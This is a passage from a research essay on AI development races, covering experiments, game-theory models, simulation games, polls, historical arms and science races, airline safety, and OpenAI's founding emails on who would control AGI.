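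Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. In each round, two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner who had made Unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The same rule applied to tied players, but not to losers, who faced no setback.

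An average race lasts nine rounds. Players who made the same choice in every round could expect these totals:

| A player's choice and the rival's | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, a player facing a Safe rival does badly by choosing Unsafe every time but well by choosing it once. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step and carries a 10% risk of a setback. The expected payoff is 99 units instead of 59 because, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, the whole prize goes to whoever is ahead, even slightly.

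Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data, and the results did not support them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict how often people chose Unsafe, but they found no such link.

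The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people had behaved in the first two. Players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between this group and each of the others is only just statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it is not significant in a regression that controls for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The three groups also played on different dates and had different mixes of nationalities. In the 10% group, 69% of players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group.

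### How players responded to each other

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, using 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival's last move was Unsafe. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move is 0.607 (p = 0.002) if the player's own last move was Safe, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. If the player's own last move was also Unsafe, the coefficient is about 1.0, which would raise 50% to 73%, though the difference between the two cases is less certain. Players were also more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so, the kind of response that sustains pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

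The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so being one step behind instead of level would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. If the regression omits players' first-round choices, the estimate shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113).

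After a player's own Unsafe move against a Safe rival, the coefficient becomes positive (−0.296 + 0.466 = +0.170), so players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be partly because only Unsafe moves create a lead, so leaders tend to be people who like making them. That could hide a real urge to catch up among the other players.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression gives each pair its own baseline tendency to take risks. In that version, neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor the player's position (p = 0.064) quite reaches the usual threshold for significance. They also caution that each move depends on everything earlier in the race, so the coefficients describe associations, not the effect of one move on the next. The response to rivals is plausible and fits how people play other repeated games, but it needs a new experiment designed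 to test it.

### The evolutionary models behind the game

The experiment builds on a model that Han and colleagues published in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates and extends that model. It belongs to evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing well rather than work out their best move in advance, so more successful strategies become more common.

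Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. One that ignores safety moves s times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but with probability p a disaster wipes out all its gains. Suppose the prize for finishing first far outweighs any income along the way. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they finish s times as quickly and each keeps its share with probability 1 − p. Measured as a rate of return, mutual safety is better when

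½ > (1 − p)s/2, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe development may still fail to spread at that level of risk, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when competing against a safe one. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer earns an average of ¼ of the prize and an unsafe one earns 3s(1 − p)/4. The safe developer earns more only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

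If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, as in the experiment, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safety spreads without regulation. Between the thresholds, developers would all do better if everyone were safe, but they end up ignoring safety because they copy one another. Below 33%, they do better if everyone ignores safety, although this counts only the developers' own gains and losses.

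When the prize is very distant, income along the way matters more, and developers may instead take more precautions than a low risk justifies. Strict rules would then hold back useful innovation. The control belief could turn this kind of race into one dominated by the final prize, by making that prize look much larger than ordinary profits. But once the prize dominates, making it even larger has no effect, because both thresholds depend only on speed.

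Cimpeanu and colleagues add networks that determine which developers compete with and copy each other. Giving every developer the same number of connections changes little, but unsafe development becomes much less common when a few developers have many connections and most have few. This suggests that regulators could concentrate on the best-connected developers. The simulations use populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers, so it is unclear whether the result applies to a handful of frontier developers.

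Repeating the calculation for an evenly uncertain rival with the experiment's own payoffs puts the switch to safety at a maximum risk of about 66%. This simple theory therefore predicts mostly Unsafe play at 60% and mostly Safe play at 90%, but real players behaved the same way at 60% as at 90%. To explain this, Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The new model roughly reproduces the pattern, but they built it after seeing the data, and it fits best when much of the behaviour is random.

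### Competition without a comparison

Every pair in the experiment competed, so the results can't show how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival. Many might have, since Unsafe moves earned more money each round. Players also had no way to go faster and stay safe, so the experiment could show when people give up safety for speed, but not whether racing requires them to.

The setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas in most models of AI races a disaster ruins careful rivals too. If their risks could hurt someone else, people might take fewer of them, or they might take more because being careful would no longer protect them. A player who fell behind in this game escaped the danger entirely, but a trailing AI company could not count on that. The money was also modest, with a maximum bonus of £5 for about 20 minutes' work.

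Earlier tournament experiments come closer to testing competition itself. Fernández Domingos and Han report that people in these experiments often take more risks when doing so improves their performance relative to others, when they have little chance of winning, or when more of the reward goes to the winner. The last effect is the most relevant to the control belief. The effects vary with the rules of the contest and with people's gender, current standing and earlier results. The experiments rarely involve repeated choices in which risky moves both speed a player's progress and add to a growing danger. Losers also miss out only on a prize and don't have to live under the winner's rules.

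### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Simulation games can include the politics that a two-button experiment leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, teams act as the governments of the United States and China and as companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most of them with 8 to 12 players. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, choose up to two policy actions and divide their research capacity between projects, and they can keep some of this secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often using dice.

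In early versions of the role-play game described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019), the facilitator sometimes spent 15 to 30 minutes briefing each player beforehand, and in other games players read about their roles on their own. Players of a later version received information sheets on each organisation and character. The facilitator told players to pursue their role's goals within real-world constraints, but to try unlikely moves occasionally. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be one the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

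When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important but put most of their own research into capabilities, then rushed to work on safety near the end. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked to stop the leader. In a few, parties agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, but usually at least one of them cheated.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI in the game because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks of AI. Some players paused development at an earlier stage, and their games often turned out better.

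Not all the players believed that one company would control everything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players often resisted a scenario in which one company becomes rich enough to "capture the future". Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so no single winner emerged. The teams still raced, which suggests that people can race hard without holding this belief.

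Fear of a rival state's control seems to have mattered more. The facilitators saw trailing states start conflicts to keep an adversary from locking in its values, even when the leading state had been very careful about safety. They came to regard agreements that guarantee each state's autonomy as critical. Such agreements would reduce enmity, as defined in the models, because a state that lost the race would still govern itself. This is the facilitators' impression from many different games, though, and they did not compare otherwise similar games with and without a guarantee.

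### Why the games may repeat their designers' assumptions

The design of Intelligence Rising encourages some of the behaviour that recurred in its games. Teams have formal victory conditions, and Avin and colleagues made AI talent scarce in the early semi-structured version partly to create "adversarial tension". In some games with a treaty, the facilitator asked each party privately whether it wanted to comply or defect, which made cheating an obvious option. A real developer can delay deployment and try again later, but a team that delays on the last turn cannot.

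Gruetzemacher and colleagues also explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. One of the lessons they list is that governments were usually slow and reactive. The design didn't guarantee this result, since players on the government teams were free to act early. But the result is much weaker evidence about real governments than it would be if the designers had given companies no head start.

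The same three people helped design the game, ran it, and drew the lessons from it. They acknowledge that they may have steered the stories, both openly and unintentionally. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on memory and some reports for clients. Most players came from groups with an interest in AI, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. Players who had already read that AI companies will race may have played them that way.

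Some evidence suggests that role-play can predict real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people who acted out a conflict together forecast its outcome better than people who only tried to imagine the other side's position. This is a good reason to use games to discover moves that a lone analyst would miss, but the number of games that ended in conflict is still not an estimate of how likely real conflict is.

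### Telling people about an arms race

Governments also respond to voters, so it matters whether talk of a race makes the public want one. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested this with 2,000 Americans. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Each of the others read a short news article with one of these messages:

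- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Support for the two was almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

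The article calling for investment to stay ahead had little effect. According to Zhang and Dafoe, the article with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27% but did not noticeably increase support for cooperation. Hawking's article also warned of a catastrophic war and had little effect, so that warning alone can't explain the result. The wording or the speaker may have mattered, or one of several comparisons may have come out large by chance. People who read Musk's warning were somewhat more likely to see the two policies as alternatives, but even among them the correlation between support for the two was only −0.12 (*Appendix C* of the survey).

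The experiment measures only how people respond to further arguments about a race, not how they respond to news of one, because even the comparison group had heard that a race was beginning. The first article comes closest to the case for racing, but its goal of staying ahead of China is an ordinary security aim and doesn't imply that the winner will control the future. A search found no newer experiments that vary how people hear about an AI race, though some may exist.

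More recent polls measure opinions without trying to change them. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June. It found that 43% thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% thought it was not too important or not at all important. More respondents thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%).

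In the poll, men were more likely than women to say that the United States is ahead (18% against 7%) and to call leadership extremely or very important (50% against 36%). Republicans differed from Democrats in the same way (17% against 9%, and 54% against 34%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of falling behind were the main reason for wanting to lead. However, these are only group averages, and many other differences between the groups could explain them.

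*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) came closer to measuring the control belief. It asked respondents how likely an AI advantage was to shift global power in favour of authoritarianism, for example by letting authoritarian governments enforce their values on the rest of the world. It also asked how much losing an AI race might affect society. But someone who fully held the control belief could still rate the authoritarian shift very unlikely if they expected the United States to win and dominate everyone else. The first question also didn't specify whether the advantage would be permanent.

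### Testing the control belief directly

None of these studies varies how strongly participants believe that advanced AI can be controlled. Fernández Domingos and Han changed the danger of taking risks but kept the prize the same. Zhang and Dafoe changed the arguments people read about a race, and players of Intelligence Rising relied on their own beliefs. The closest evidence comes from the tournament experiments on winner-takes-all rewards, which concern the size of a prize within one contest.

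A direct test could have the same pairs run several races in a row. In one version, each race would have its own prize. In the other, the winner of the first race would also decide how to divide the money from all the later ones. The experimenters could keep the total prize money equal in both versions, so that any difference came from the prospect of lasting control rather than from a larger reward. If players chose separately whether to buy extra speed and whether to cut safety, the experimenters could tell whether that prospect made them race harder, take more risks, or both. A third group with no rival would show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

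## Evidence from earlier races in science, weapons and industry

In real races people compete for careers, profits or national survival, so their behaviour can show things that a game played for a few pounds cannot. It is also harder to interpret, because who faces a rival is not random. The most careful measurements come from a branch of biology in which thousands of laboratories do similar work and objective scores measure its quality.

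### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a crystal, scanning it with X-rays and fitting a model to the data. The first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 newly solved structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive records when each team collected its data and submitted its structure, how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them.

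Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team submitted a near-identical structure before the first team's became public. This measure misses cases where scientists feared a rival but none appeared. They therefore also estimated how promising each protein would have looked beforehand, by predicting its citations from features such as its organism, its gene and the number of earlier papers about it.

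Scientists were about 60% more likely to end up racing over proteins at the 90th percentile of promise than over those at the 10th (roughly 10% against 6%). They finished work on the more promising proteins about two and a half months faster, and its quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

To test whether careless scientists prefer promising proteins, Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist. A quality gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remained, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. They also controlled for the size of the molecule, a strong predictor of quality, in case promising proteins are harder to solve. This shrank the original gap by only about 10%.

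Structural genomics groups provide a better check on difficulty. They aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. As proteins became more promising, the quality of these groups' structures fell by about 0.26 standard deviations, while other laboratories' fell by 0.65. If difficulty explained everything, the two declines would be equally steep. These groups also spent almost two months longer on promising proteins, while other scientists hurried. Hill and Stein attribute the differences, about 0.4 standard deviations of quality and four months of work, to competition.

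Teams in an observed race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were not measurably worse, which fits less well with the claim that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein argue that a late-stage race is a poor guide to how much competition the scientists expected. That is reasonable, but it means the case for lower quality depends on indirect comparisons.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival was either very unlikely or very likely. Among the 309 who answered, those told a rival was unlikely expected to take 17 months, and those told one was likely expected to take 11. With a likely rival, planned quality checks fell by only 3.4% on average, and by 5% to 10% for the most important ones, such as repeating key experiments. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave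 similar answers. Only a minority replied, and they reported only what they intended to do, but the results suggest that competition affects speed much more than deliberate checking.

The prize in these races is modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that losing teams receive 21% fewer citations, and an earlier draft (Hill and Stein, 2023) describes the contests as "not winner-take-all". People can therefore rush and do worse work without believing that the winner will control anything.

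AI developers also work in secret on problems that their rivals can see are promising, and they gain by being first. But they have no agreed safety score that outsiders can look up, and the consequences of a mistake may be much harder to reverse. Later teams eventually closed about three-quarters of the quality gap in protein structures, which Hill and Stein estimate cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. On average, the best version of a structure appeared 4.1 years after the first. AI developers can also repair many faults in their models after release, but they can't undo a disaster.

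### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, began with a fear much closer to the control belief. Scientists who had fled Europe were terrified that Hitler would get the bomb first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones and had started earlier.

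Fear of a German bomb peaked just as the Americans moved from research to production. Their progress had convinced them that a bomb was feasible, which made a German one seem more likely. At almost the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort and gave it low priority.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that German work on a bomb was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that while real doubts remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". That June the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, spoke of the race to congressmen in the past tense. In November the scientist leading the Allied investigation in Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

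The work continued as the fear of a German bomb faded in 1944. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, spending was highest that year. A graph in the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* shows staff and spending falling rapidly only after the autumn of 1945, when the war was over. Wellerstein writes that only one scientist, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos because the race with Germany had ended.

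In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls asking other scientists why they stayed on the bomb project. The most common answer was "pure and simple scientific curiosity", the wish to see whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would hurt their careers. Rotblat also recalls Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

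A mistaken belief about Germany's bomb programme helped to start the Manhattan Project, which continued after the belief had been corrected. The war with Japan was another reason to finish the bomb, so we can't tell how far momentum alone would have carried the project. Still, the case shows that when an outcome is frightening enough, evidence that it is unlikely can become almost irrelevant. If a German bomb would have been intolerable, even a small chance of one was enough for Groves to continue. Someone who believes that a rival's AI could bring permanent domination can reason in the same way.

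The Manhattan Project, which some people want to copy for AGI, had a clear end point, a working bomb. A Lawfare article argues that AI has no such end point, and that the leader's advances often help rivals catch up. AI competitors are also easier to observe. Anyone can test a rival company's released models, so nobody has to guess whether it is working on advanced AI. A government could still make Compton's mistake about intentions, by assuming that another state must be trying to build superintelligence because the government's own experts think it is possible.

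### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it was also pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In theory, enough ICBMs could have destroyed American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* traces the CIA and Air Force estimates, and a history released by the Department of Defense gives the national estimate from 1959.

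| Who made the estimate, and when | Date it referred to | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 1960 | 500 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 1960 | 100 |
| National estimate, 1959 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| CIA, early 1960 | End of 1960 | 36 |

The Soviet Union had deployed two intercontinental ballistic missiles by the end of 1960, and it never had more than the United States during the supposed missile gap. In September 1961, new intelligence reduced the estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Air Force intelligence dissented, with an estimate of about 50.

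Part of the error came from counting what the Soviet Union could build instead of what it was likely to build. High numbers also benefited the Air Force, which wanted missiles, and John F. Kennedy, who was running for president. In a speech quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kennedy blamed "complacent miscalculations" for losing the missile race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and explained privately that what mattered was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

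The American build-up continued after the discovery that there was no missile gap. Reeves recounts in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy was soon promising to do whatever it took "to protect our lead". According to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, White House adviser Carl Kaysen argued that planners had based the missile target on exaggerated estimates and that too large a force might provoke a Soviet build-up. Officials nevertheless set the number of ICBMs at 1,200 that November.

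This may have been rational, since the revised estimate still predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 and a significant increase after that, and the two countries were in a crisis over Berlin. But the justification had changed from catching up to staying ahead. Correcting a government's belief that it is behind may therefore do little to slow it down, because the same fear of domination can justify keeping a lead.

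The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) includes AI among the technologies now commonly said to be in an arms race. In AI too, developers and officials who want more money can gain when a rival looks strong, and the rival may enjoy the prestige. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that counting battleships, missiles or bombs used to show who was ahead. AI has no simple count that could correct an exaggerated view of a rival's strength.

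### Two treaties from 1972

States have sometimes given up a weapon that might have brought a decisive advantage. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide missile defences, which could have undermined nuclear deterrence. The treaty lasted 30 years and limited each country to defending two small areas, reduced to one in 1974.

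Both sides could check compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty from space, because a national defence needed huge radars that took years to build. When the Soviet Union put a large radar in a forbidden location in Siberia, the United States noticed, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. Each side also gave up little by limiting its defences, because the defences of the time didn't work well and the other side could overwhelm them with more missiles. Both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles, so the treaty stopped only one part of the arms race. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty to build defences against smaller nuclear powers.

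The Biological Weapons Convention, also opened for signature in 1972, went further by banning a whole class of weapons. The United States had already renounced its own programme in 1969. But the convention had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. One reason was apparently a belief that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union kept racing after the United States had stopped because it could not see, or would not believe, that its rival had stopped.

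AI shares features with both cases, because large data centres are as visible as radars but the work inside them is as hard to classify as work in a biology laboratory. The superpowers gave up little immediate benefit when they limited missile defence, whereas AI already earns its developers a great deal of money. Both superpowers in 1972 could also accept parity, unlike a government that fully believed it could control advanced AI.

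### Competition and accidents among airlines

Weapons programmes show how fear of a rival can drive effort, but they provide little systematic evidence about safety. Airlines provide much more because they compete hard and officials investigate their accidents.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher in one year was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents in the next, for example 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average record, so it is unlikely that the link exists simply because good managers produce both profits and safety.

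The link was strongest for smaller airlines, with no clear effect for the largest. This difference was sharper for near misses and other incidents between 1981 and 1986. Small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of profit margin, while large airlines reported more incidents when their profits were higher, but airlines had some discretion over what they reported.

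Low profits can result from expensive fuel or a recession as well as from competition, so deregulation is a more direct test of how competition affects safety. Rose explains in a review that the government suppressed price competition until 1978, so airlines competed on service. Rose found no rise in accidents after deregulation, although critics blamed it for making flying more dangerous. McKenzie, in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, quotes one critic who wrote that intense price competition had a "deleterious effect" on safety.

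The two findings are compatible, because competition could have done some harm without reversing the long-term fall in accident rates. By Rose's basic estimate, accidents would rise by about 5% if competition cut every airline's margin by five percentage points. Over the whole period, accident rates fell by roughly 7% a year as aircraft and air traffic control improved.

Later work found a more complicated link between financial strain and safety. In research publicised by Brigham Young University, Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. They were least safe when they were close to their financial targets, perhaps because small savings on safety could then determine whether they met them. This resembles the models in which close races are the most dangerous, although the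 airlines were trying to meet a target rather than beat a particular rival.

### Liability, regulation and visible accidents

Rose's account of why airlines invest in safety helps to explain why competition did so little visible damage. A safer airline can pay less for insurance, attract staff at lower wages and charge higher fares. These rewards depend on insurers, staff and passengers being able to judge how safe the airline is, which they can't do from its accident record alone. For an airline with 300,000 flights a year, the improvement that Rose associates with better profits would prevent about one accident every 13 years, too few for passengers to notice.

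Regulators can set a minimum level of safety that doesn't depend on what passengers notice. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspects American airlines and can punish violations, so market pressure fully determines an airline's safety spending only if the airline would choose to exceed the FAA's standards. Rose suggests that closer inspection of the largest carriers may be one reason their safety varied less with their profits.

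AI customers quickly notice when a model gives wrong answers or breaks their software, and they can switch to another, so competition should make models more reliable in these ways. Customers can't easily tell whether a model would behave dangerously in a situation that has never arisen, and there is no record like that of a million routine flights from which to estimate the risk. A developer under pressure could therefore cut work on preventing such behavior without losing customers. AI also has no long-established regulator like the FAA to set minimum safety standards.

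Liability gives a company less reason to take precautions when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $10 billion of expected damage, so it is well worth buying. But a developer with assets of $50 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $500 million in expectation, and it would do better financially to skip it. Insurers can usually cover the claims from an airline crash, and they charge careless airlines more. In an AI catastrophe, most of the losses would fall on people who had never bought anything from the developer.

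## What AI developers' own records say about their motives

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". That December the two launched OpenAI as a non-profit with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and other researchers.

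These messages are public mainly because Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails, and Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the trial exhibits one by one.

On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, took two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had missed the three-year deadline for bringing them (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, so the trial did not settle the question of anyone's motives. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune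 (2026) reported.

The OpenAI founders' writings from 2015 are better evidence of their motives than their later statements in court, because at that time OpenAI had no product to protect and nobody knew what it would become.

### An alliance against Google

Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders feared what its head, Demis Hassabis, might do with a lead in AI. Field reports that Musk's first idea for OpenAI's name was "Freemind", to signal the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman wanted to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought the safest future was one in which many people shared its power. But he also proposed that a group of five people, made up of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, should decide how to use the technology for the good of the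 world when the answer wasn't obvious.

The clearest link in the archived emails between fear of a rival's control and a decision to compete harder concerns pay for new researchers. In February 2016, Brockman asked how much to offer them. Musk replied, "Let's go higher", and added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". If DeepMind won, he wrote, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

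Ordinary competition was also pushing up pay. Brockman's message mentions one researcher earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and another with a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from there. Two months later, a journalist sent Musk's office remarks by Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that machines would not be "superhuman" unless people really messed something up. So Facebook could bid heavily for the same researchers while Zuckerberg, its chief executive, publicly dismissed the idea behind the control belief.

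The emails show what OpenAI's founders thought Hassabis wanted, and they may have been wrong. In January 2016 Musk received a message warning that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and could be "very dangerous". The sender's name is redacted in the archive, but Field's later, longer list identifies him as Hassabis. Sutskever partly agreed with the warning. He wrote that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, because publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe system, and Musk answered, "Yup".

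The following month Musk told the others that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He thought that, because of DeepMind's resources, its chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Compton had reasoned similarly about German physicists in 1942.

### The argument over who would hold control

By mid-2017 OpenAI needed far more money. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and then to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that with enough funding, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Musk and the others agreed that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, so they had to decide who would control the company that replaced or joined it.

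A draft division of shares gave Musk 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. Musk wanted to appoint four directors to their three, and expected to have "initial control of the company". But his share of the votes would fall to about a quarter as the board grew to 16 members, the size he thought right if the board "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Brockman and Sutskever could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years. According to notes by Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis, their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

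On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could still lead to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they did not want a company in which Musk could "become a dictator" if he chose to.

Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they feared he would change his mind as AGI came closer. He had also told them that they could always leave. They replied that once a company was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. The same commitment problem can make a state attack a rising rival. Nine minutes after they sent the letter, Musk wrote, "Discussions are over", and refused to fund OpenAI further until they firmly committed to staying.

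Musk also presented control as a precaution. The month before, Zilis had explained that Musk wanted control to keep the new company from "going squirrely". Both sides thought AGI in the wrong hands would be a disaster, and each worried more about the other side controlling it than about controlling it themselves.

Later accounts make Musk look worse. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified that Musk had spoken of perhaps passing control to his children. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents in a lawsuit and were given more than eight years after the events, so they deserve less weight than the letter.

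### From one laboratory to several rivals

OpenAI remained a non-profit for the time being, and Musk began arguing that it should merge into Tesla. In January 2018 he wrote that without dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". The next day he called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". His stated reason for the merger was therefore to stop one company from dominating AI.

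Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published, record that he and Sutskever most wanted a for-profit company that Musk didn't control, but preferred even the non-profit to Tesla. The notes also record that Sutskever didn't want to be locked into a strategy that depended on Tesla. In an earlier letter to Musk, the two men had objected that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission.

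Musk left the board in February 2018. In texts quoted in Field's later list, he told Zilis he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, writing that otherwise there was "a very low probability of a good future". Musk doubted he could. By December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% unless its resources and execution changed dramatically, and wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

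Altman turned to investors, and in 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first backers could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft soon invested in it. Altman told Musk in 2020 that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise". He justified the partnership by the need to compete and didn't mention who would control the future. Musk raised that question in May 2023, when he worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". By then Musk had started a competitor, xAI, which OpenAI dates to March of that year.

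The belief that a developer could control advanced AI united OpenAI's founders while Google seemed likely to win the race. Once they took seriously the chance that OpenAI might win, each founder's power over the company became a danger to the others. The group, which had formed to counterbalance Google, split into two competing companies.

### Money and status in the same records

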